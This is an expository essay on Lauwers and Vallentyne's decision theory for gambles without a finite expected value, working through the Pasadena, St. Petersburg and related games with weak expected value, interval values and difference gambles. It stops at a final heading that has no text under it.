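# Lauwers and Vallentyne's Decision Theory for Gambles Without a Finite Expected Value

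## Gambles that expected value cannot rank

In *Decision Theory without Finite Standard Expected Value* (*Economics and Philosophy*, 2016; online 2015), Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne propose a way to rank gambles whose expected value is infinite or does not exist. They value a gamble by its average payoff over a great many repetitions, an idea they take from the philosopher Kenny Easwaran. To compare two gambles, they take the difference between the payoffs in each possible state of the world and value that difference in the same way, extending a suggestion of the philosopher Mark Colyvan.

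### Standard expected value and the order of adding

In this literature, a gamble is an option that assigns a payoff to each possible state of the world. A state is one complete way the relevant chance events can turn out, and each state has a probability. The usual way to value a gamble is to multiply each payoff by the probability of its state and add up the results. The order of addition doesn't matter when there are finitely many states, but it can matter when there are infinitely many, and then there may be no single number that is the sum.

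Whether the order matters depends on two totals. Put the positive terms in one pile and the negative terms in another. If at least one pile has a finite total, every order of adding gives the same answer, namely the positive total minus the negative total. That answer is a finite number if both totals are finite, and plus or minus infinity if only one is. If both totals are infinite, the answer would have to be infinity minus infinity, which has no value. The standard expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs weighted by probability, when the order of adding makes no difference. So it can be finite, infinite, or missing altogether. (Meacham, in *Difference Minimizing Theory*, draws the terms as boxes above and below a horizontal axis. The expected value is the area above minus the area below, and it goes missing when both areas are infinite.)

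The St. Petersburg game is the old example of an infinite expected value. Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in a letter of 1713, and in the now standard version someone flips a fair coin until it comes up heads. If the first heads comes on flip n, the player wins 2^n. The chance of that is 1/2^n, so every possible outcome contributes exactly 1 to the sum:

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ... = ∞

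None of the terms is negative, so their order doesn't affect the sum, and the standard expected value is infinite. Yet every prize is finite, and the player has a three in four chance of winning no more than 4. Gabriel Cramér in 1728 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 answered that extra money is worth less the more one already has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, modern decision theorists find this answer too narrow, because one can always raise the prizes enough to offset the declining value of each extra amount. The modern game therefore pays 2^n units of value, whatever the prizes consist of. Payoffs from here on are in these units.

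An infinite expected value is at least an answer of sorts. The Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004, does not have even that. The coin works as before, but now the player gains 2^n/n if n is odd and loses 2^n/n if n is even. The payoffs run +2, −2, +8/3, −4, +32/5 and so on. Weighted by their probabilities, they give

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − ...

Added in this order, the terms come to log 2 (the natural logarithm), about 0.69. But the positive terms alone, 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + ..., add up to infinity, and so do the negative ones, so the total depends on the order. It takes only a little algebra to get a different total out of the same terms. Halve the series and put a zero in front of each term:

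0 + 1/2 + 0 − 1/4 + 0 + 1/6 + 0 − 1/8 + ... = 0.5 log 2

Now add this to the original series, position by position. The terms in the second, sixth and tenth places cancel, those in the fourth and eighth double up, and what remains is

1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + ... = 1.5 log 2, about 1.04.

These are the terms of the Pasadena game, each used once, but with two gains now coming before each loss. A different order can make the total approach 100: gains are added until the running total passes 100, then losses until it drops below, then gains again, and so on. This works because the gains alone add up without limit, as do the losses, while the individual terms shrink towards zero. Bernhard Riemann's rearrangement theorem states that any series of this kind can be reordered to total any number, or plus or minus infinity.

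The natural order of the flips does not seem to be enough reason to treat log 2 as the right answer. Nover and Hájek imagine the rules of the game written on a stack of cards, one for each possible outcome. Dropping the cards and picking them up in a different order does not change the game, so it is hard to see why it should change the game's value.

### Why a missing value matters

The Altadena game pays one unit more than Pasadena however the coin lands (3 instead of 2, −1 instead of −2, and so on), yet it has no standard expected value either. Meacham observes that neither game therefore has a higher expected value than the other, and that standard theory permits a player to choose Pasadena. Terrence Fine also proved that the standard axioms of decision theory are consistent with any finite values for these games, including a higher value for Pasadena than for Altadena. Hájek and Nover,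 in *Complex Expectations* (2008), took that result as a reason to reject the standard theory and ask for new axioms.

Expected value also cannot be used to compare the Pasadena game with ordinary options. Tarsney notes in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) that anyone who goes by expected value alone may choose either the game or a sure payoff of 100. The problem also affects everyday choices. In an example from Hájek and Michael Smithson, a diner choosing between pizza and Chinese food gives a minuscule probability to ending up in a Pasadena game along the way. However good the pizza is, neither dinner then has an expected value.

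Baker argued in *Putting Expectations in Order* (2007) that decision theory gives several conflicting verdicts on Pasadena rather than none, and that the theory is right to be sensitive to the order of adding. It is fair to say there are several verdicts if every order counts as a legitimate calculation, but on the definition above none does, so there is no verdict. Either way, the player still can't use the theory to decide whether to pay 1 for a Pasadena ticket or whether to swap it for an Altadena one.

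### Long-run averages

Easwaran's solution starts from the reason people trust expected values, which is largely about the results of repeated play. Two theorems describe these results, and both hold for ordinary gambles.

The strong law of large numbers is about the running average of the payoffs in a single endless run of plays. With probability one, this average converges to the expected value, which means that for any margin, however small, the average eventually stays within that margin of the expected value. The weak law is about a number of plays fixed in advance. If that number is large enough, the average at the end is very likely to be close to the expected value, but the weak law does not rule out that the average moves away again if play continues.

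In *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations* (2011), Sprenger and Heesen report Easwaran's proof that the running average of payoffs in the Pasadena game never settles and, with probability one, eventually takes values as high and as low as one likes. But after any particular large number of plays, the average is probably near log 2. Both facts result from rare, huge payoffs. A payoff ten times the number of plays so far shifts the average by about ten. Such payoffs become rarer as play goes on, so one is unlikely to have just happened, but their frequency falls so slowly that they never stop occurring.

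Easwaran (2008), in *Strong and weak expectations*, used the weaker kind of convergence to define a value. Let S_n be the total payoff from n independent plays of a gamble. The weak expected value of the gamble is the number μ for which, however small the margin δ,

the probability that S_n/n differs from μ by δ or more goes to 0 as n grows.

In words, it is the number that the average payoff is ever more likely to be close to. When the standard expected value is finite, the weak one equals it, so nothing changes for ordinary gambles. Easwaran's thought was that a person who repeatedly pays slightly more than this for a play will very probably end up behind, and that the price of a single play should respect that fact. (Sprenger and Heesen deny that it settles what one play is worth, as does Alexander, in *Expectations and choiceworthiness* (2011).)

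### The test for a finite weak expected value

Simulating millions of plays is no way to find out whether μ exists. A classical theorem, usually credited to Andrey Kolmogorov and William Feller, gives a test that needs only the payoffs and their probabilities. A gamble has a finite weak expected value exactly when it meets both of these conditions:

- **Thin tails:** x times the probability of a payoff larger in size than x goes to zero as x grows.
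- **Convergent truncated means:** set every payoff larger in size than x to zero and take the expected value of what is left. As x grows, these truncated means approach a finite number.

That number is then the weak expected value.

This works because, with thin tails, the cut-off very probably changes nothing in the long run. With n plays and a cut-off at n, the chance that at least one payoff exceeds n in absolute value is at most n times the chance that a single payoff does, and thin tails ensure that this product approaches zero as n grows. Thin tails also keep the spread of the remaining payoffs small enough for their average to lie close to the truncated mean. So if the truncated means approach μ, the average payoff does too.

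For Pasadena, let x be a cut-off and m the last flip whose payoff is no larger than x in size. A larger payoff requires m tails in a row, which has probability 1/2^m. Since x is smaller than the size of the next payoff, 2^(m+1)/(m+1), the product of x and this probability is less than 2/(m+1). This bound goes to zero as m grows, so the distribution's tails are thin. The truncated mean is 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − ... up to the term for flip m, and it approaches log 2. Dropping the cards doesn't change this value, because the cut-off sorts payoffs by size and ignores their order in the list. Altadena pays one unit more on every play, so its value is 1 + log 2, which ranks it above Pasadena.

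St. Petersburg fails. If x is exactly 2^m, the chance of a larger prize is 1/2^m, and the product is 1, no matter how large m is. Between powers of two it rises towards 2 and drops back. It never goes to zero. Some worked values for both games:

| Cut-off x | Pasadena: x times chance of a larger payoff | Pasadena: truncated mean | St. Petersburg: x times chance of a larger payoff | St. Petersburg: truncated mean |
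|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.583 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.746 | 1.56 | 6 |
| 1 million | 0.06 | 0.673 | 1.91 | 19 |
| 1 trillion | 0.03 | 0.704 | 1.82 | 39 |

The Pasadena columns also show how slowly the average becomes predictable. After a million plays, there is still nearly a 6% chance that a single payoff exceeded a million in size, which alone would move the average by more than 1. In a long series of 2^m St. Petersburg plays, the chance that at least one prize exceeds the number of plays stays at about 63%. The truncated means also grow without limit, so the average has no finite number to approach.

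A gamble can also pass one half of the test and fail the other. Paul Bartha's Arroyo game, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pays n + 1 with probability 1/(n(n+1)), as a gain for odd n and a loss for even n. The weighted terms are again 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − ..., and the truncated means again approach log 2. But x times the chance of a gain or loss larger than x approaches 1 instead of 0, so the average payoff does not converge to log 2 or any other number, and Arroyo has no weak expected value.

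The test also gives a value to gambles that include a small chance of the Pasadena game. Suppose a dinner worth 10 has a chance p of being replaced by a Pasadena game. The tails of this mixture are still thin, and its truncated means approach 10(1 − p) + p log 2. For a tiny p that is very nearly 10, as one would hope. If the replacement is a St. Petersburg game instead, the mixture fails the test however small p is, because multiplying the product in the table by p makes it smaller but does not send it to zero.

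### What the theory assumes

Lauwers and Vallentyne assume risk neutrality, which means valuing ordinary gambles at exactly their expected value. For example, an even chance of 0 or 20 is as good as a sure 10. This still allows extra money to become less useful as a person gets more of it, because the payoffs are measured in units of value, not money. But it excludes views like Lara Buchak's, on which small probabilities get less weight than they do in expected value.

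They also assume that value has an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius. The zero point and unit are matters of convention, but one difference in value can meaningfully be twice as large as another. Long-run averages fit such a scale well because adding a constant to every payoff adds the same constant to the average, and doubling every payoff doubles the average.

The states must be countable, meaning one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. The coin games qualify because they have one state for each flip on which the first heads could come. (Endless tails is also possible, but it has probability zero.) A dart that could land on any point of a line qualifies only if one first sorts the points into a countable number of regions.

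Finally, every payoff must be finite, although there need not be a largest one, and the games above have none. Pascal's wager therefore falls outside the theory, because its prize, eternal salvation, is supposed to be infinitely good. Averaging would be little help with such a prize. Given any chance of winning it, the long-run average becomes infinite as soon as one play succeeds, so a good chance of salvation and a poor one would have the same average. Meacham also sets infinite payoffs aside, though he thinks decision theory will eventually have to admit them.

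## How Lauwers and Vallentyne value and compare such gambles

Lauwers and Vallentyne start from Easwaran's principle that a gamble with a weak expected value is worth that value, which makes the Pasadena game worth log 2. They add further principles for gambles that have no weak expected value and for pairs of gambles that can't be compared by valuing each on its own.

### One play and many plays

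The case for the starting principle is Easwaran's argument that nobody should pay a price for one play that would very probably leave a regular player behind. If the overpayment is small, "probably" can take a very long time to arrive. Someone who pays just 0.01 too much for each Pasadena ticket has overpaid by 500 billion in total after 50 trillion plays. But there is still about a 38% chance that at least one of those plays won more than a trillion. (Such a win requires the first heads to come on flip 47 or a later odd flip. That has probability 4/3 × 1/2^47, which makes about 0.47 such wins in 50 trillion plays on average.)

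Alexander argues in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, using a modified Pasadena game, that the weak expected value can be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth, so one should not price a single play by it without further information. Lauwers and Vallentyne can reply that ordinary expected values are open to the same complaint. A one in a million chance of winning 2 million is worth 2 to a risk-neutral person, though a single play almost always pays nothing. Anyone who objects to that is objecting to risk neutrality, which the theory assumes. This seems a good reply to the complaint that one play rarely resembles the average, but it gives no reason to go by the average when the standard expected value doesn't exist.

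Sprenger and Heesen object that going by where the average will very probably be ignores the small chance that it will be somewhere else, and they ask why one should ignore that particular set of outcomes. For any fixed number of plays, there is a level so low that the average has less than a one in a million chance of falling below it. If chances that small don't matter, one may ignore the extremely low averages and keep the extremely high ones. The remaining averages have a lower bound but no upper bound, and their expected value is infinite. Ignoring the extremely high averages instead makes it minus infinity. One could insist on treating both ends evenly, but Sprenger and Heesen regard this as assuming what needs to be shown.

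A defender can answer that the definition of weak expected value doesn't delete any outcomes or require anyone to choose which ones to ignore. Log 2 is the only number that the average is increasingly likely to be close to as the number of plays grows. But the objection raises a harder problem. The average of a trillion Pasadena plays is also a gamble with no standard expected value, and risk-neutral people don't normally value a gamble at the number it will probably be close to. If they did, the one in a million chance of 2 million would be worth nothing to them.

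The best argument for weak expected value is probably that it never overrules a finite expected value and that, when there isn't one, it still ranks the Altadena game above the Pasadena game and doesn't depend on the order in which the terms are added. This is an argument from the principle's verdicts, and Lauwers and Vallentyne present the principle in much the same way. They find it compelling but don't claim to give a compelling defence of it. They describe their aim as outlining a framework and making it plausible through examples.

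Sprenger and Heesen would rather put a ceiling on utility, so that no amount of money can be worth more than some maximum to a given person. Every gamble over money then has a finite expected utility. They also prove a theorem that explains why log 2 seemed right. If a gamble pays the average of n Pasadena plays, the price each person puts on it approaches log 2 as n grows, even if their utility functions are very different. This happens because the average is near log 2 with high probability, and in the remaining cases the utility can only be off by a limited amount, so those cases matter less and less. People may still name different prices for a single play, and Sprenger and Heesen see nothing irrational in that.

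Lauwers and Vallentyne measure payoffs in units of value, so the declining usefulness of money is no reason to put a ceiling on them. A ceiling would require a limit to value itself. Such a limit is believable for one person's enjoyment of life, but less so for moral value if every additional life counts as much as the last, and they leave open which kind of value is at stake. In favor of a ceiling, Sprenger and Heesen point out that without one, a rational person would trade a long and happy life for a 1 in 10^100 chance of something better still. Lauwers and Vallentyne's risk neutrality commits them to accepting such trades if the prize is large enough, a view known as fanaticism.

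### Infinite value

Lauwers and Vallentyne extend weak expected value, so far defined only as a finite number, to gambles whose average payoff grows without limit. A gamble has infinite weak value if, for every number k, the chance that the average exceeds k approaches 1 as the number of plays grows. St. Petersburg qualifies, as it should, and so do some gambles that have no standard expected value. One of the paper's examples keeps the losses of Pasadena but pays 4, 64, 1,024 and so on when the first heads comes on an odd flip. The gains and the losses both have infinite totals, but the gains far outweigh the losses.

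A more delicate case is Pasadena with every gain raised by 1%. The payoffs are now 2.02, −2, 2.69, −4, 6.46 and so on. The tails are still thin, so after many plays the average is probably close to the truncated mean. That mean is larger than Pasadena's by

0.01 × (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + ...)

up to the cut-off, and this sum grows without limit. So the game has infinite weak value, and the theory ranks it above every finite sum.

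The growth is almost unimaginably slow, as a short calculation that is not in the paper shows. If the cut-off lets in the first N flips, the sum in brackets is about ½ log N + 0.635, so the truncated mean is about

0.693 + 0.01 × (½ log N + 0.635).

This exceeds 1 only when log N is above about 60.1, or N is above about 10^26. With a cut-off at a trillion, the truncated mean is only 0.73. If the game stopped after a trillion trillion flips and paid nothing in that case, it would be worth less than 1. Its infinite value therefore depends entirely on outcomes that would take longer than a human lifetime to reach.

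Still, it is hard to accept the rest of the theory and reject this conclusion. The only change to Pasadena is a bonus equal to 1% of each gain. The bonus is never negative, and its standard expected value is infinite. If a gamble with infinite expected value is worth more than any finite sum on its own, it is not clear why the bonus should be worth less when added to a game worth log 2.

### Interval value

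In other gambles the truncated mean neither settles near one number nor grows without limit. One such gamble has payoffs of the same sizes as the Pasadena game, 2^n/n, but with different signs. The payoffs are gains for as long as another gain would keep the truncated mean at or below 1, then losses for as long as another loss would keep it at or above 0, and so on in turn. The first flip is a gain, the next two are losses, flips 4 to 7 are gains, flips 8 to 18 are losses, and flips 19 to 48 are gains. Each flip changes the mean by only 1/n, so each swing takes almost three times as many flips as the one before, but the swings never end. The truncated mean is about 0.02 at a cut-off around 15,000, about 0.99 at around 6 trillion, and close to 0 again at around 5 × 10^36.

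The tails are as thin as Pasadena's, so the average follows the truncated mean. For some large numbers of plays it is probably near 0, for others near 1, and it is always unlikely to be much outside that range. Lauwers and Vallentyne give the game the interval value [0,1]. In general, with S_n as the total payoff from n plays, the ends of the interval are

lower end = the supremum of all k for which Pr(S_n/n ≥ k) → 1

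upper end = the infimum of all k for which Pr(S_n/n ≤ k) → 1.

The supremum is the least number that none of these k exceeds, and the infimum is the greatest number that none of them falls below. Lauwers and Vallentyne call the lower end a "greatest lower bound", which has to mean this supremum. The values of k for which the chance approaches 1 can come arbitrarily close to the lower end without including it. For example, an even chance of 0 or 20 is worth 10. The average still falls below 10 almost half the time as the number of plays grows, so k = 10 fails the condition. Every k below 10 meets it, so the lower end is 10.

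The lower end is −∞ if no k qualifies for it and ∞ if every k does. The upper end is ∞ if no k qualifies for it and −∞ if every k does. A gamble with a finite weak expected value μ therefore has the interval [μ,μ], and one whose weak expected value is ∞ has [∞,∞].

At the other extreme is the symmetric St. Petersburg game, in which a further coin toss decides whether the player wins or loses the usual 2^n. All of its truncated means are 0, but its tails are too thick for the average payoff over a series of plays to settle at 0. In a series of any length, there is a chance of about 1% or more that some payoff is more than 100 times the number of plays in size. That payoff is a loss half the time, and by symmetry there is at least an even chance that the other plays don't make up any of it. So the average is below −100 in at least about 1 in 400 such series. The same argument works for any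 other level, and for gains as well as losses, so the interval is [−∞,∞].

Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, defends a rival theory on which this game is worth 0. The theory removes the same small probability from the top and bottom of a gamble's range, takes the expected value of the rest, and finds the limit as the probability removed shrinks to 0. Wilkinson holds that anyone drawn to expected value should be indifferent between a sure amount and a gamble symmetric around it. Whether that is right depends on why one cares about expected value. If the reason is long-run averages, symmetry isn't enough, because someone who plays this game repeatedly has no reason to expect an average near 0.

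Intervals also allow comparisons. If one gamble has the value [4,5] and another [2,3], the average of the first will very probably exceed that of the second by at least 4 − 3 = 1 and at most 5 − 2 = 3, give or take a small margin. The first is therefore 1 to 3 units better. The gap may keep moving between those limits for ever, so the range is not an estimate of some unknown exact difference.

Meacham does not object to the intervals, but he uses a simpler test in his own theory. He prefers a gamble to nothing if its tails are tame enough and its truncated means are all positive from some cut-off onwards.

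### Comparing gambles by their differences

When two gambles both have infinite value, subtracting one value from the other gives infinity minus infinity. Two such gambles need not be equally good, because an infinite value only places a gamble above all those with finite value. Colyvan's Petrograd game, for example, pays one unit more than the St. Petersburg game however the coin lands, so it is plainly better, even though both games have value ∞.

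Colyvan's relative expectation theory of 2008 deals with this by subtracting first. In each state, take what one gamble pays minus what the other pays, and find the standard expected value of these differences. For Petrograd minus St. Petersburg it is 1. The method also works when neither gamble is better in every state. Suppose an altered St. Petersburg game pays 0.2 less than the original if the first flip is heads, and 1 more otherwise:

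| First heads on flip | Probability | St. Petersburg | Altered game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | 17 | +1 |
| 5 or later | 1/16 | 2^n | 2^n + 1 | +1 |

The expected difference is ½ × (−0.2) + ½ × 1 = 0.4, so the altered game is 0.4 units better.

One infinitely valuable gamble can be 0.4 units better than another. The 0.4 is the value of a separate gamble, the difference gamble, whose payoff is always either −0.2 or 1, so finding it doesn't require subtracting one infinity from another. If two players bet on the same coin, one in each game, both of their averages grow without limit over many plays, while the gap between the averages settles at 0.4.

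The states have to be fine enough for the subtraction to make sense. Colyvan and Hájek, in *Making Ado Without Expectations*, conclude that relative expectation theory only partly solves the problems about missing expectations. One of their worries is about gambles that seem to have no states in common, such as a bet that pays 5 if a coin lands heads and a bet that pays 6 if a die shows an even number. Meacham answers by letting each state describe both the coin and the die. This gives four equally likely states, in which the die bet pays 1 more than the coin bet, 5 less, 6 more and the same amount. The expected difference is 0.5, which matches the difference between the ordinary expected values, 3 and 2.5.

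Relative expectation theory gives no answer if the difference gamble itself has no standard expected value. Add Pasadena to St. Petersburg, using the same coin for both, so that the payoffs are 4, 2, 10.67, 12 and so on. The sum and plain St. Petersburg are both infinitely valuable, and they differ by exactly a Pasadena game. Colyvan's theory is silent on this pair, as it is on the choice between Pasadena and nothing. Lauwers and Vallentyne value the difference by its long-run average, like any other gamble, and conclude that the sum is log 2 units better. Their final principle covers intervals too:

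**If the difference gamble X−Y has the interval value [m,n], then X is m to n units better than Y.**

If m and n are both negative, X is worse. If m is below 0 and n is above 0, the gambles are incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other.

The principle also applies to a case that Meacham raises against Colyvan, in which Altadena and Pasadena are played with separate coins. A large gain in one game can then coincide with any result in the other, so the difference between them has no standard expected value. But the average difference over many plays is still the Altadena average minus the Pasadena average, which is very probably close to (1 + log 2) − log 2 = 1. Altadena is therefore 1 unit better, just as it is when the games share a coin.

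Another of Meacham's worries about Colyvan's theory also applies to Lauwers and Vallentyne's. Subtracting state by state requires each state to have the same probability whichever gamble one takes. Suppose a friend will toss a coin that favours the player two to one if the player stakes 2, but a fair coin if the player stakes 1. The larger bet has an expected value of 2/3 and the smaller one of 0, but there is no single set of probabilities for heads and tails to use in averaging the differences. Meacham notes that the problem doesn't arise in causal decision theory, which judges options by what they would bring about. On that approach, a state could specify how the toss would turn out under either bet.

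### Why the difference principle includes the interval rule

The comparison of [4,5] with [2,3] relied on a rule about the intervals of two separate gambles. Lauwers and Vallentyne prove in a footnote that the rule follows from the difference principle, so they don't need it as an extra assumption. Let X have the value [a,b] and Y the value [c,d], with finite ends, and choose any small margin δ. By the definition of the ends, the chance that X's average is at least a − δ approaches 1, and so does the chance that Y's average is at most d + δ. The chance that either of these fails is no more than the two separate chances of failure added together, so it approaches 0. When both hold, the average of X−Y is at least

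(a − δ) − (d + δ) = a − d − 2δ.

Since δ can be as small as we like, the lower end of X−Y is at least a − d. Similarly, its upper end is at most b − c. The margin is necessary because the chance that the average reaches the lower end itself may never approach 1, as in the example of 0 or 20.

The difference principle can also be more exact than the rule. If we compare the game worth [0,1] with itself using only the two intervals, it is somewhere between 1 unit worse and 1 unit better than itself. But the difference gamble pays 0 in every state, so the difference is exactly 0.

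The same reasoning shows that "at least as good as" is transitive, a result that is not in the paper. Count X as at least as good as Y when the lower end of X−Y is 0 or more. Suppose that X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z. In every state,

X − Z = (X − Y) + (Y − Z).

If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then for any margin δ > 0, the chance that the averages of X−Y and Y−Z are both at least −δ approaches 1 as the number of plays grows. When both are, the average of X−Z is at least −2δ. Since δ can be as small as we like, the lower end of X−Z is 0 or more, so X is at least as good as Z. Incomparability is not transitive. A sure 1 is incomparable with the symmetric St. Petersburg game, and that game is incomparable with a sure 0, but a sure 1 is better than a sure 0.

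## Why two gambles with the same odds and payoffs need not be equally good

The difference principle compares what two gambles pay in the same state. Much of decision theory evaluates gambles only by how likely each payoff is, and for gambles with finite expected values the two approaches agree. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showed in *Preference for Equivalent Random Variables* (2009) that they can disagree when expected values are infinite. Lauwers and Vallentyne adapt their example to argue that two gambles can offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities without being equally good.

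### Averaging two St. Petersburg games

Coin one is flipped until it first lands heads, on flip n, and coin two is flipped once. W is the ordinary St. Petersburg game on coin one. SP1 pays 2^(n+1) if coin two lands heads and 2 if it lands tails. SP2 swaps these two payoffs.

| First heads on flip | Coin two | Probability | W | SP1 | SP2 | Average of SP1 and SP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | 1/4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
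| 1 | tails | 1/4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | heads | 1/8 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | tails | 1/8 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| n | heads | 1/2^(n+1) | 2^n | 2^(n+1) | 2 | 2^n + 1 |
| n | tails | 1/2^(n+1) | 2^n | 2 | 2^(n+1) | 2^n + 1 |

SP1 and SP2 both have the St. Petersburg odds, so each pays 2 half the time, 4 a quarter of the time, 8 an eighth of the time and so on. Yet their average pays 1 more than W in every state.

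A theory that ranks gambles by odds and payoffs alone has to call W, SP1 and SP2 equally good. If it accepts state-by-state dominance, it also has to call the average of SP1 and SP2 better than W. So it must deny this premise:

**If W is at least as good as X and at least as good as Y, then W is at least as good as the average of X and Y.**

The premise's exact wording matters. If it were only that the average can't be better than W when neither X nor Y is, Lauwers and Vallentyne's own theory would violate it. SP1−W pays 2^n on heads and 2 − 2^n on tails, which is a symmetric St. Petersburg game plus a bonus of 2 on tails. Its interval value is [−∞,∞], so SP1 and W are incomparable, as are SP2 and W. So neither SP1 nor SP2 is better than W, but their average is.

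The premise in bold does follow from the difference principle, by a short argument that is not in the paper. In every state,

W − (X + Y)/2 = ½(W − X) + ½(W − Y).

If the long-run averages of W−X and W−Y are both very unlikely to fall more than slightly below zero, the same is true of the left-hand side.

The extra unit depends on how the games are limited. If the organiser stops coin one after 100 flips and pays nothing when no heads has appeared, W has an expected value of 100, while SP1 and SP2 are each worth almost 101. If the organiser instead lets the coin run but cancels every prize above 2^100, all three are worth exactly 100. Both limits disappear as 100 is replaced by larger numbers, and the odds alone give no reason to prefer the comparison that makes the games equal.

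### The case against stochastic dominance

Let W* be the same game as W, but with the lowest payoff raised from 2 to 2.1. W* stochastically dominates both SP1 and SP2, because it has the same chance as they do of paying at least any given amount, except for amounts just above 2, where its chance is higher. But the average of SP1 and SP2 still pays more than W* in every state (3 against 2.1, 5 against 4, 9 against 8, and so on). Someone who accepts stochastic dominance must therefore prefer W* to both SP1 and SP2, but prefer their average to W*.

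That person can also lose by acting on these preferences. If they hold one SP1 ticket and one SP2 ticket and swap each for a W* ticket on the same coins, each swap looks like an improvement, but in total they lose 1.8 if the first flip is heads and 2 otherwise. They could avoid the loss by treating the two tickets as a package, though it is odd that a risk-neutral person should need to.

Lauwers and Vallentyne keep state-by-state dominance and reject stochastic dominance as a general principle. W* and SP1 are incomparable on their theory because the extra 0.1 raises the average difference by only 0.05, and that difference has no limits in either direction.

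The difference principle still often agrees with stochastic dominance, including in one case where Lauwers and Vallentyne say it does not rank the two gambles. SP3 pays 0 if coin two lands heads and 2^n if it lands tails, and SP1 stochastically dominates it. The difference gamble SP1−SP3 pays 2^(n+1) on heads and 2 − 2^n on tails. For each n, the gain adds 1 to the truncated mean and the loss subtracts about ½. The truncated mean keeps growing as the cut-off rises, from 9.5 at a million to 19.5 at a trillion.

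Because the tails are thick, a growing truncated mean does not by itself prove that the average payoff is likely to grow without limit. The following argument, also not in the paper, completes the proof. For N plays, the cut-off is N log₂ N. A single play exceeds any size x with probability less than 3/x, so the chance that any of the N plays exceeds the cut-off is less than 3/log₂ N, which goes to zero. The truncated payoffs have a mean of at least roughly ½ log₂ N, and the standard deviation of their average over N plays is at most about √(3 log₂ N). As N increases, the mean outgrows any multiple of this standard deviation, so the probability that the average exceeds any given number approaches 1. SP1−SP3 therefore has the interval value [∞,∞], and SP1 ranks infinitely higher than SP3.

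The argument with W* still holds after this correction. In W*−SP1, the large gains and losses are equally likely and nearly equal in size, so the truncated mean doesn't grow.

Lauwers and Vallentyne make the same kind of slip in a note in their 2014 draft, where they call two of Martin Peterson's games incomparable. The games are identical except that Leningradskij adds a St. Petersburg game in a state with probability 1/4, and Petrogradskij adds one in a state with probability 1/8. The extra prizes in Leningradskij add twice as much to the truncated mean at each level as those in Petrogradskij, so by the argument above Leningradskij is infinitely better.

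### Swapping heads and tails

Incomparability is harder to accept for SP1 and SP2, which differ only in whether heads or tails on coin two wins the large prize. If they are incomparable, SP1 with an extra million in every state is still not better than SP2, because the difference between them is worth [−∞,∞] and adding a million leaves that interval unchanged.

In the 2014 draft, Lauwers and Vallentyne argued that a similar pair, with 0 in place of the 2, was incomparable. They proposed a converse to the difference principle: X is m to n units better than Y *only* if X−Y has the interval value [m,n]. They reasoned that judgements of value must rest on long-run averages, but they admitted that the converse was controversial and didn't try to defend it. They also conjectured that there are no sound comparisons beyond those that follow from the difference principle and from giving the value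 0 to a gamble that always pays 0. In the published paper, however, they suspected that some restricted rule would make SP1 and SP2 equally good.

The obvious rule is isomorphism, which says that two gambles are equally good if their states can be paired so that both states in each pair have the same probability and payoff. The rule applies to SP1 and SP2, because we can pair heads with tails for each n. It doesn't apply to SP1 and W, although they have the same odds, because SP1 pays 2 in infinitely many states and W pays 2 in only two.

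An example with a third coin shows why the rule needs a restriction (this example and the next calculation are not in the paper). Suppose that whenever coin two lands heads, someone flips coin three until it lands heads, with no effect on any payoff. W now pays 2 in states with probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. In the first state, coin two lands tails. In the others, coin two lands heads and coin three takes one flip, two flips and so on. SP1 pays 2 in states with the same probabilities. The states also match in this way for 4, 8 and every higher prize, so W and SP1 are now isomorphic. It is hard to believe that adding a coin that affects no payoff could make them equally good.

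If a restricted rule did make SP1 and SP2 equally good, though, it would be natural to add that the average of two equally good gambles is as good as either. The average of SP1 and SP2 always pays 1 unit more than W, so SP1 would be exactly 1 unit better than W, despite having the same odds. This agrees with the version that stops after 100 flips.

### Gambles played in stages

Lauwers and Vallentyne disagree about gambles that take place in stages. According to a note in the draft, Vallentyne finds weak expected value compelling in general, while Lauwers finds it compelling only for single-stage lotteries. Their further work, cited in the note, appeared in 2017 as *A Tree Can Make a Difference*.

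The regrouped Pasadena series is a simple example of the difficulty, though it does not come from Lauwers and Vallentyne's work. The first group contains flips 1, 3 and 2, the second contains 5, 7 and 4, the third contains 9, 11 and 6, and so on. One draw picks a group and a second picks a flip within it, with chances that reproduce the original odds. The first group contributes 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 = 5/6 to the expected value and has probability 7/8, so the rest of the gamble is worth 0.95 once that group is drawn. The second group is worth 0.91, the third 1.96, and later groups are worth more still.

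Whatever the first draw, the remaining gamble is an ordinary one with an expected value above 0.91. Yet the whole gamble is the Pasadena game, which has a weak expected value of 0.69. Someone who follows the theory will therefore sell a ticket for 0.8 even though they know it will be worth more than 0.91 after the first draw. If they instead value each group and then average over the groups, the ticket is worth 1.5 log 2, about 1.04.

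When expected values can be infinite, a gamble that is better after every possible result of the first stage need not be better overall. Suppose there are two St. Petersburg games with separate coins. If the first is played first, it pays a finite amount, so the unplayed second game is then worth more. If the second is played first, the same reasoning favors the first, but the two games can't each be better than the other. This only partly defends weak expected value, because in the Pasadena example every value is finite and the person still sells for too little.

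In the lecture *Backward Expectation*, Lauwers (2018) promoted a single rule for lotteries with one, two or more stages. The rule gives the ordinary expected value whenever the lottery still has one after its stages are merged.

### Matching payoffs by rank

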